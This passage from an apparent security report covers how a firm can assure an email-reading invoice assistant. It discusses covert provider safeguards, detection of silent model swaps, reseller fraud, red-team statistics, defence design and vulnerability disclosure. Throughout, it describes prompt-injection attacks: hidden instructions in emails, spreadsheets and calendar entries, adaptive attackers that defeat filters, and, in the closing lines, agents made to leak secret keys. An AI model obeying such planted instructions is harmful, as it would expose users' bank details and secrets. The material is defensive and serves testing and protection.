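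Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that critics feared it would harm academic work that depends on measuring the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports accusations of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* was wrong to report that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. But a customer would never have learned that the policy had affected a particular answer.

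Anthropic backed down within 48 hours, and requests that trip this classifier now get the same visible treatment as the others. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could keep it narrow and release the model sooner. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be sturdy, which takes time and produces more false alarms. The company called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

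The reasoning for hiding the safeguard had some merit. Providers make the same argument for keeping attack methods secret, and Anthropic warned that the visible version would, as the argument predicted, stop more harmless requests. But if customers know that some answers are secretly made worse, they have reason to suspect any odd answer, including the great majority that nobody has altered. thezvi thought that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have done less damage, but accepted that Anthropic had good reason to keep rivals from using the model this way. The developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

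Users can't be expected to notice such a downgrade without being told. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user said they were moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a research paper, and that the model's work was good enough that they wouldn't have known without the notice.

The mailbox firm is not building a frontier model, but the visible version matters to it. By default, Anthropic blocks a flagged API request and returns a reason. Developers can instead choose to have another model answer automatically, and the response then records the switch. Early on, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade. A stranger could plausibly add a line about biology to a malicious email so that a weaker model reads it. In Anthropic's coding test, injection attempts succeeded about fifteen times as often against Opus 4.8, the fallback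 in June, as against Mythos 5. A newer fallback such as Opus 5 would remove most of that difference. With either fallback, the firm has to test that model as well as the one it chose.

Anthropic also replaced the original passage in the card and recorded the replacement in a changelog at the front. A customer who opens the card today won't find the 0.03% figure. It is worth saving a dated copy of any card used to make a decision.

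### Which changes should providers have to announce?

Laws and codes often require a provider to report a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose definitions based on what the change does. The provider would have to repeat its evaluations after a jump in abilities, a marked shift in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability. It would have to update the documentation if the model's answers to a large set of fixed prompts drifted measurably. It would record changes to components around the model, such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools, in a public log within a set time.

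The log of component changes would be the most useful part for the mailbox firm. A provider could loosen a classifier that catches hidden instructions without changing the model's abilities, and the firm would want to know that week. The log would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic had announced the component but did not tell users each time it acted.

The researchers offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and someone would have to decide which behaviours count. A provider could keep its model steady on the reference prompts while its behaviour changed on others. Secret or rotating prompts would make this harder, but not impossible. Providers would also resist the cost and the loss of flexibility. Outsiders would still need a way to check the provider's announcements.

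Independent auditors with access to the provider's systems could check that the model served is the one that was evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change, with automated monitoring of API behaviour between audits. No such system is in general use, so for now customers can only look for changes in a model by examining its output.

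### How to detect a change from outside

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so sending a prompt twice and comparing the answers isn't enough to show whether the model has changed. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software allows when it picks each token. Even with the randomness turned off, the calculation can come out slightly differently depending on which other customers' requests the machine is processing at the same time. A useful test therefore compares two sets of answers to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

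Some APIs make this easy because they return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, in logarithmic form, along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this:

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times. Each time, request one token of output and the log probabilities. Store them as the baseline.
2. Later, do the same again.
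3. For each token, average the ten values from each date and take the difference, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences over all tokens is the score, *S*.
4. Mix the twenty responses, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and recompute *S*. Repeat this many times.
5. If only a small share of the random deals, say 1%, produces a score as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

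The last step needs a strict threshold, because a firm that tested every hour and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test would get more than one a day on average.

To compare methods, the researchers altered small open models in known ways, for instance by retraining them briefly or deleting some of the weights. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

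| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cheapest test, which relies on log probabilities, was also the most accurate, because a change to the weights shifts nearly every probability, but most shifts are too small to change the text. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

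For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. At temperature zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token because one token is much more likely than the others. For a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and the answer flips between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The tester sends many short random prompts three times each, keeps those whose answers differed, and samples each of these 50 times to record the baseline. A later check needs only three answers to each of five such prompts.

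If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same one time in four even when nothing has changed, so the method averages over several prompts. In a controlled test on a similar set of altered models, it reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text cost $67 and reached 0.88.

The researchers then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days. Together AI's changelog explains one of them, since the company had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one twice the size. Log-probability tracking of 189 endpoints over four months gave comparable rates, with about 0.8 changes a year per endpoint at the host Chutes, 1.3 on Azure and 2.2 at Fireworks. Most of these endpoints serve inexpensive models on third-party hosts, so the rates may not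 hold for a flagship model served by its own maker. The method also fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, as with many of the strongest closed models, because the tester can't see the first token.

A change that affects only some requests is harder to catch. At the worst point of Anthropic's routing bug, two or three of fifteen test requests would have reached a faulty server, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed a test called IRIS to detect such partial changes. They ask a model for random digits or coin flips, which models produce with characteristic biases, and count the answers that look unlike the genuine model's. When a gateway diverted 30% of requests to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases where nothing was diverted. Those results cover only pairs of models that the test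 could separate well. Halving the diverted share roughly doubles the number of queries needed, so a provider that diverts 1% is fairly safe from discovery.

A test that flags a change in the served model doesn't show what changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists innocent causes that can look like a swapped model, including a different temperature, a new default system prompt or new server software. The remedy it describes requires a copy of the genuine weights, which a customer of a closed model cannot have.

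These methods have two further limits for a firm worried about security. First, they compare the model with its own past, and the earliest baseline a customer can record comes from its first day of access, after the provider has finished its evaluation. A steady result shows that the model is still the one the firm started with, but it doesn't show that this is the model described in the system card. Second, they look for change in general, so they can miss a change that affects only certain requests. A new classifier that acts only on suspicious emails will not change the reply to the letter "x". The methods would also have missed the hidden safeguards on Fable 5, which acted only on requests about building language models.

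### Resellers that sell one model under another's name

Some sellers of model access are neither the model's maker nor an authorised host. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models through undisclosed routes, often to people in countries where the makers do not sell. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of them.

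The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. They sent questions chosen to distinguish models and compared the answers with a library of answers from known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 did not match the advertised model, and three more matched but differed unusually much from the original. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it.

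Errors in the method can't explain this. The researchers built six test endpoints, three that served the model they claimed to and three that didn't. The matching test wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time and missed a false one 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce about one false positive. A second test, which compares whole collections of answers, missed nearly 19% of the false endpoints. Still, three services over a few months of 2025 are limited evidence about the whole market.

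A service can also match the official model's fingerprint and still perform much worse. All three services appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's API to about 37% on theirs. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. In one jailbreak test, the same endpoints looked safer than Google's, with a harmfulness score of about 0.67 against 0.90, so a security test run through a reseller can mislead in either direction. Price had no measurable relation to how much accuracy a service lost.

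A reseller's customer has the advantage of being able to compare the service with the official API. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that sends both services questions about facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, where models differ most. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms on 16 controls with no substitution, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. The mailbox firm's simpler option is to avoid such resellers, since a reseller would also be reading the firm's suppliers' emails.

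### A routine for the mailbox firm

The firm should check that the provider documents the snapshot's full identifier as fixed, then request the model by that identifier and never by an alias. If it buys through a host, it should ask the host about numerical precision, filters and retirement dates. The firm should record the identifier, date and settings next to the published results it relied on, so that whoever maintains the assistant later can see which decision depended on which model.

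For every request, the application should log the model name requested, the name returned, the time, the host, the number of tokens, the delay, any refusal reason or notice that another model answered, and the server configuration code if the API returns one. All of these come from the provider and prove nothing about the weights, but most changes are not attempts to deceive, and an accurate label will reveal them. Without a log, the firm could not work out which emails a faulty or substituted model had handled.

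The firm then needs a fixed set of tests to run before launch, on a schedule, and whenever a label changes or a quick daily check finds a problem. Most of the set should be ordinary supplier emails and harmless copies of attacks, sent through the real application with the same settings and scored the same way each time, as far as the provider's terms allow this. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If successful attacks rise from 2 in 100 attempts to 5 in 100, the difference may well be chance. A rise from 10 in 500 to 25 in 500 is hard to explain that way, provided the attempts are spread over many different emails. The firm should keep the old answers as well as the scores, because a change in the style of the answers may be the first sign that something else has changed.

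Finally, the firm needs a second snapshot to switch to, ideally from another provider. It needs to put that snapshot through the same tests before an emergency, including tests of how the model treats hidden text. Until the snapshot is ready, the assistant can draft replies for a person to send, with its access to bank details turned off. The firm will need this plan even if nothing goes wrong, because providers retire snapshots, and it will eventually have to replace every pinned model with one it has not yet tested.

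## Testing the application and limiting what it may do

The mailbox firm can supplement the provider's tests by attacking its own assistant, which no provider has tested, before a stranger does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a sentence can be harmless in a chatbot without tools but dangerous in an agent allowed to write to a database.

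### What testing through the API can reach

The firm should test a copy of the assistant that contains invented suppliers and fake bank details, with a sending tool that records messages instead of delivering them. Before testing, the firm should decide what counts as a successful attack, such as a fake account number in a message to an outside address, or a search for files unrelated to the sender. A program can find these in the record of tool calls, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds suspicious.

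The test emails should cover every route by which an outsider's text reaches the model, including attachments, calendar invitations and stored files that outsiders sent. They should also include honest emails that resemble attacks, such as one from a supplier who asks the firm to disregard an earlier message and use a new address. Without these, an assistant that ignored every request would score very well on security despite being useless. The firm can measure how much its own protections add by repeating the tests with them switched off. It should also withhold some of the test emails from the engineers who tune the assistant, because otherwise they will tune it to those particular emails.

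This is "black-box" testing, in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare it to doing biology without a microscope. They want outside evaluators to get deeper access, from token probabilities and internal activity up to the full weights, partly to look for backdoors that a tester would never trigger by chance. That is a good argument for giving regulators and specialist auditors such access. It would help the mailbox firm less, because nobody there could interpret a model's internal activity.

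Because the firm has only black-box access, it often can't tell why an attack failed. The model may have recognised the hidden instruction, the provider's classifier may have blocked it, or the model may have failed to read the attachment. Whatever the reason, the result holds only until the provider or the firm changes something, and it doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried.

### How much a clean result proves

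Suppose the firm sends 300 attack emails and none succeeds. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. The general shortcut, known as the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent attempts without a success.

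The firm's clean result is compatible with an attack success rate as high as 1% per attempt, although the true rate may be far lower. At 1%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of breaking the assistant at least once.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a break in 500 tries, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
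| 30 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The firm's 300 emails are probably not independent either. They might consist of 30 scenarios with ten wordings of each, and an assistant that resists one wording will often resist the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 emails count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 5%. When no attack succeeds, the firm cannot estimate *ρ* from the results, so the cautious choice is to count only the 30 scenarios, which raises the bound to 9.5%. Any further budget is then better spent on new scenarios than on new wordings.

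The same problem arises when the test subjects are people. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers who approved or refused an AI agent's requests. They did not treat the decisions as independent, because the same volunteer may be careless in several decisions, and many volunteers may be confused by the same scenario.

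If three of the 300 attacks succeed, and the attempts are independent, the true rate is plausibly between 0.2% and 2.9%. The three successful emails are more useful to the firm than the percentage, because its engineers can read them and find out what went wrong. Once they have fixed the fault, they need fresh emails to measure the new rate.

### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

Any such bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and real attackers change their methods when they fail. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, first against a fixed attack from a popular benchmark and then against versions that a program revised over six rounds, using only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks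 succeeded.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. A filter can do well on a fixed list of attacks by learning what they look like, which is much easier than learning what makes an instruction malicious.

Those experiments used small or older models. The best current models resist attacks far better but are not immune. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that Gemini 4 Argon, without Google's protections around the model, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 automated tries and in 66% when it had 320. Weaker attacking models had almost no success against Argon in 150 tries, so the firm should test with the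 most capable attacker it can afford.

A failed search for attacks can also mean that the search was broken. *RAISED*, a 2026 paper on training models to resist injection, tested its defended models with an automated attacker. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper explicitly declines to count this as evidence of robustness. The mailbox firm can check its own search by first running its attacker against a version of the assistant with no protections. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the finished product is little evidence that the product is secure.

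### Price, bans and terms of service

Model fees are low for simple tests and higher for adaptive ones. If handling one email costs five cents, 300 test emails cost $15. An adaptive attacker that makes 100 tries in each of 300 scenarios needs 30,000 runs, which cost $1,500, and the firm has to pay again for every model it considers and every new snapshot. Providers also limit how many requests an account may send per minute, so a large test can take days or slow down the live assistant. The salary of someone who can design good tests will usually cost a small firm more than the fees or the delays.

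Losing the account would be worse. When a customer sends hundreds of malicious instructions, a provider that watches for abuse may not be able to tell a test from an attack. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and warned that enforcement of their terms could shut out researchers who were testing models. Few had adequate appeals processes. A researcher who loses an account loses a project, but the mailbox firm would also lose the assistant that answers its suppliers. The firm should get written permission before testing and ask whether a separate test account would keep the live one safe.

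The terms of service may also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking or have clauses that could be read as doing so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a provider could plausibly interpret to cover benchmarking. Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The host Together AI also prohibits benchmarking, so a firm that rents a model through a host has to read both the host's terms and the model provider's.

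The competing-product clauses probably don't apply to a firm that tests its own invoice assistant, because the firm is not building a rival to Claude. It takes a larger risk if it publishes a comparison of several providers, which is what other customers would find most useful.

Outside testing is the usual remedy proposed for providers' secrecy, but it can't work if the provider decides who may test. This is the main argument for a legal safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test in good faith. Abraham and Bucknall suggest protecting benchmarking done for governance, auditing or academic research. The testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the provider within a set time.

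Brundage and colleagues add that a safe harbour must cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a promise not to sue is little use to a tester who has lost access to the model. They reject blanket immunity and would attach conditions such as responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive information. These conditions partly answer the most serious objection, that attackers would call themselves researchers, but a provider still has to decide whom to believe while the suspicious requests are arriving.

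Providers could offer much of this protection without waiting for legislators, by publishing what testing they permit and promising not to retaliate. That would suit the mailbox firm better than a statute limited to non-commercial research, which would not cover the firm because it tests for its own commercial benefit. The firm needs a sentence in its contract that allows it to test the security of its own application.

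### From a success rate to an expected loss

Even a generous testing budget leaves the firm unsure of the success rate, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The firm has a much better idea of how much damage a successful attack could do, because it decides what the assistant can reach. A rough estimate combines the two:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × damage per success

Suppose a firm's assistant receives 50 malicious emails a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success exposes bank details at a cost of €40,000. The expected loss is €40,000 a year. Switching to a model that is twice as resistant would halve it. If the firm instead removed the assistant's access to bank details, so that the worst outcome was a misleading reply that took €200 of staff time to correct, the expected loss would fall to €200. Even if all 50 attacks succeeded, the loss would be €10,000, a quarter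 of the original estimate, so the firm can rely on that limit without knowing the success rate.

If a single leak could ruin the firm, it should judge its risk by the largest possible loss rather than the average. The largest loss, too, depends more on the application's permissions than on the model.

### Narrow permissions

The assistant described so far can search all the firm's files and write to anyone, but telling a supplier when an invoice will be paid requires neither. The firm could replace the file search with a tool that takes an invoice number and returns only the payment date, after checking that the invoice belongs to the supplier who is asking. It could also restrict the sending tool to the address on file for that supplier. Ordinary code would enforce both rules, so they would still apply if an attacker hijacked the model.

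Limits on single actions are not enough when small actions add up. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents should ask for authorisation, included an attack that split one large payment into small ones. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers limited the total, after which it always failed. The mailbox firm faces an equivalent risk if its assistant reveals one harmless record per email and someone sends a thousand emails. A daily cap per sender would contain that risk.

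The application can also check the model's output before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check on outgoing text, written in ordinary code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%, but later attacks built on earlier ones, so the real bound is looser. Such a check also works best on secrets with a fixed form, such as account numbers. It would probably miss a paraphrase of another supplier's contract terms.

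### Keeping strangers' text away from actions

A more thorough approach is to design the application so that text from outsiders cannot decide what happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs and work through several examples, including an email and calendar assistant.

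In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email a particular address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can still change what the email says. In the dual-LLM design, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the outside text. A second model has the tools but never sees that text, and handles the first model's results only as labelled placeholders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the quarantined model can still tamper with a reply it drafts and smuggle out any private data it was given.

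Their example assumes that the user gives the orders and the emails are only material for the task. The mailbox firm's assistant is harder to protect because the stranger's email is itself the request. Ma and colleagues found this kind of task the most dangerous in the AutoDojo tests. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, 87.5% of fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 43% to 64% when the user had at least named the action.

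The firm can get around this by writing the plans itself. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an invoice number and one label from a short list, such as "payment date", "copy of invoice" or "other". Code checks the number, looks up the answer, puts it into a template and sends it to the address on file. Emails labelled "other" go to a person. At worst, a malicious email gets the wrong label or makes the assistant send a supplier information about its own invoice. The firm can no longer answer unusual questions automatically, and its replies will sound like templates.

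How much usefulness such designs cost in general is the weak point of the evidence for them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 open-ended tasks in which an agent has to change its plan as it goes and follow some helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a request to log in before paying. These are some of their results with GPT-4o:

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
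|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10% | 2% |
| Tool Filter, which picks the allowed tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent, which applies rules to each tool call | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which combines a plan with later checks | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

The low attack rates make these defences look better than they are, since an agent that gets nothing done is hard to hijack. But AgentDyn's tasks are also unusually hard for designs that plan ahead. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark where only six of 97 tasks need a change of plan, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites that result,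 which came from a stronger model than GPT-4o. How many tasks a defended agent fails to complete therefore seems to depend mostly on how predictable the work is. Questions about invoices are very predictable, and the firm can hand the exceptions to a person, which the agents in AgentDyn could not do.

Evidence on how well such designs resist adaptive attackers is encouraging but thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, where it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point and note that stronger attacks remain untried. In the AutoDojo tests, Progent and DRIFT kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task. Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points in those tests, while DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude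 Haiku 4.5 completed from 70% to 46%.

The main contrary evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so restricting which tools the agent may use achieves little. The mailbox firm avoids this problem by giving its assistant tools that each do one small thing.

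### Asking a person before acting

Human approval is the most common protection for agents, and it works less well than people expect. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user had said must not leave the firm. The volunteers saw requests of this kind, half of them harmful, in one of four displays:

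| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

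Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it around the consequence brought a further gain, but this may be due to chance, because the estimate is compatible with no effect. Real reviewers will probably do worse than these volunteers, who were looking for problems and found them in half of the requests.

Users also review prompts less carefully as approving them becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The website Hyrax reports a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while a classifier stopped 89%. The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic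 was making the case for its classifier, and commands are harder to read than emails, so the exact figures may not apply to email. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without asking.

The mailbox firm should therefore request approval rarely and give the reviewer detailed information when it does. It might require approval only when a reply contains an attachment or goes to a new address, and show the reviewer where the information came from and who will receive it. The application has to compile that display from its own records, because a hijacked model could describe its action misleadingly. Requesting approval rarely is also risky, because it protects only against the actions the firm thought to include.

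The same records are useful after an attack. If the application logs each tool call, the data it returned, the result of every check and who approved the action, along with model names and times, the firm can work out which suppliers were affected. An alert on unusual activity, such as one sender asking about 40 invoices in an hour, can cut an attack short, although a log alone prevents nothing. The firm has to protect the log as carefully as the mailbox because the two contain much of the same information.

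### Where the provider's data still matters

The firm hardly needs the provider's attack success rate for an assistant limited to narrow tools, fixed labels and templates. Even if the model followed every hidden instruction, it could not send out bank details it never receives. The missing evaluation results therefore matter much less for this assistant than for the one the firm first planned.

They matter again as soon as the work needs judgment. If the firm wants the assistant to negotiate a late payment, the model has to read the supplier's argument, the contract and the account history, then write a free-form reply. No rule in code can distinguish a sensible concession from one suggested by a hidden sentence. The firm has to rely on the model's resistance to such manipulation and on a human reviewer, without knowing how reliable either is. Good design also can't protect emails stored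 on the provider's servers or expose a backdoor in the model's weights.

Missing data limits what a firm can use a model for, even when nothing goes wrong. If a firm knew that only one attack in 100,000 succeeded against its model, it might reasonably let the model draft and send routine replies in its own words. Without that figure, the firm can't tell the model from one that gives way to one attack in 50, so it has to restrict both equally, and its staff go on answering those emails by hand.

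## Learning of weaknesses found after launch

Suppose the mailbox firm lets its assistant open attachments, and months after launch a security researcher discovers that the model often obeys instructions hidden in a certain kind of spreadsheet. The firm would want to know that day, but whether it ever finds out depends on the researcher and the provider, who may both be unaware that the assistant exists.

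### How news of a software flaw travels

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually wait for the maker to patch it before they publish, which is called coordinated disclosure. The maker's advisory gives the flaw's CVE identifier and a severity score from 0 to 10, and automatic scanners alert customers who have never heard of the finder.

Numbering authorities, many of them software makers, assign these identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign one. It can't block an identifier for a public flaw just by refusing, because if it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme has to decide.

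The spreadsheet weakness would take a different route:

| Step | Flaw in a software library | Weakness in a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | To the maintainers | To the provider, often through a bug bounty scheme that pays finders |
| Proof | Usually a test that works every time | An attack that works some of the time |
| Identifier | CVE number | Usually none |
| Fix | A new version that the customer installs | Retraining or a new safeguard, which the provider applies |
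| News to customers | Public advisory and automatic scans | Whatever the provider decides to publish |

### Why the usual identifiers fit badly

A CVE record normally lists the affected and corrected versions. A snapshot's identifier could specify the version of a model's weights, but it stays the same when the provider adds a classifier, and the customer has nothing to install. The mailbox firm could still use a record to check the emails its assistant handled while the weakness was present, and to test whether the fix works in its own application.

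Attacks that work only some of the time cause more trouble. If an attack works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success, and may reasonably close the report as impossible to reproduce. Testing a fix has the same problem, because 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. If retraining cuts the rate from 30% to 3%, someone has to decide whether the flaw still exists. After an incomplete fix, the CVE rules let an authority give the remaining flaw a new number or keep the old one, but they set no success rate below which a flaw counts as fixed. The usual severity score doesn't help either, since it grades an attack's complexity only as low or high.

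Finally, the same attack may work on models from several companies. Under the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code get a single identifier, and separate identifiers are recommended for those that don't share code. Rival models share little or no code, so one attack could end up with several identifiers. Thousands of applications can also inherit a weakness from one model. When an application inherits a weakness from a library, its advisory should cite the library's identifier, but a developer can't do the same for a model if nobody has assigned an identifier.

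NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks, not models. It regards susceptibility to adversarial input as a statistical property of models that developers must deal with when they design the application. That is sound design advice, but it makes it more important to tell developers about weaknesses found after launch. They need to know, for example, that spreadsheets have turned out to be far more dangerous inputs than plain email.

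### What the CVE programme accepts

Under the rules, numbering authorities must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. They should publicly disclose a vulnerability if anyone besides the supplier has to act on it or assess the risk. The spreadsheet weakness would qualify for disclosure if the authority accepted that it is a vulnerability.

In practice, the programme has focused on applications built on AI models. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get identifiers. The working group behind it stressed that most issues arise in these applications rather than in the models themselves. No final playbook appears to be public.

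The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, also has a separate entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records referred to it. The newest look like any other software record. One covers the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix up to version 2.52.0 and recommends version 2.53.0. The number of prompt-injection records is probably higher than 29, because the entry directs some indirect injections to other categories. But 29 is still very few compared with the more than 8,300 records of all kinds that a single numbering authority, VulnCheck, had in the previous 180 days.

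Two American agencies add information to CVE records. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the CVE programme's sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. It adds triage notes to prompt-injection records, such as whether a working exploit exists and whether an attacker could automate it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to aim to fully analyse every record in its own database. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that NIST gave up that goal on 15 April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. A record about a little-known email assistant is unlikely to be among the first analysed.

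Much of the CVE Program's current work on AI concerns flaws that AI finds in other people's software. The programme held a forum on the subject in July (CVE Program, 2026). Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which has the same focus, would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers for six months. A person would have to validate each finding, and the companies would have to notify the supplier before publishing and keep avoidable exposure to a minimum. The pilot sets no matching duties for reports that outsiders send these companies about their own models.

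Programs for reporting weaknesses have also been slow to adapt. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, wrote in April that most of them still treated AI services like ordinary APIs and had no categories for failures specific to AI. It suggested that a draft federal profile might remedy this.

### Three coding agents and one prompt injection

A case from spring 2026 shows how little of a vulnerability report can reach customers, even when the flaw can be tied to a software version. It involved three coding agents (programs that use a model to review or change software): Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three worked on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store code, and read text that outsiders can submit. The researcher Aonan Guan, with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University, found that one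 pattern of prompt injection could make each agent leak a project's secret keys.

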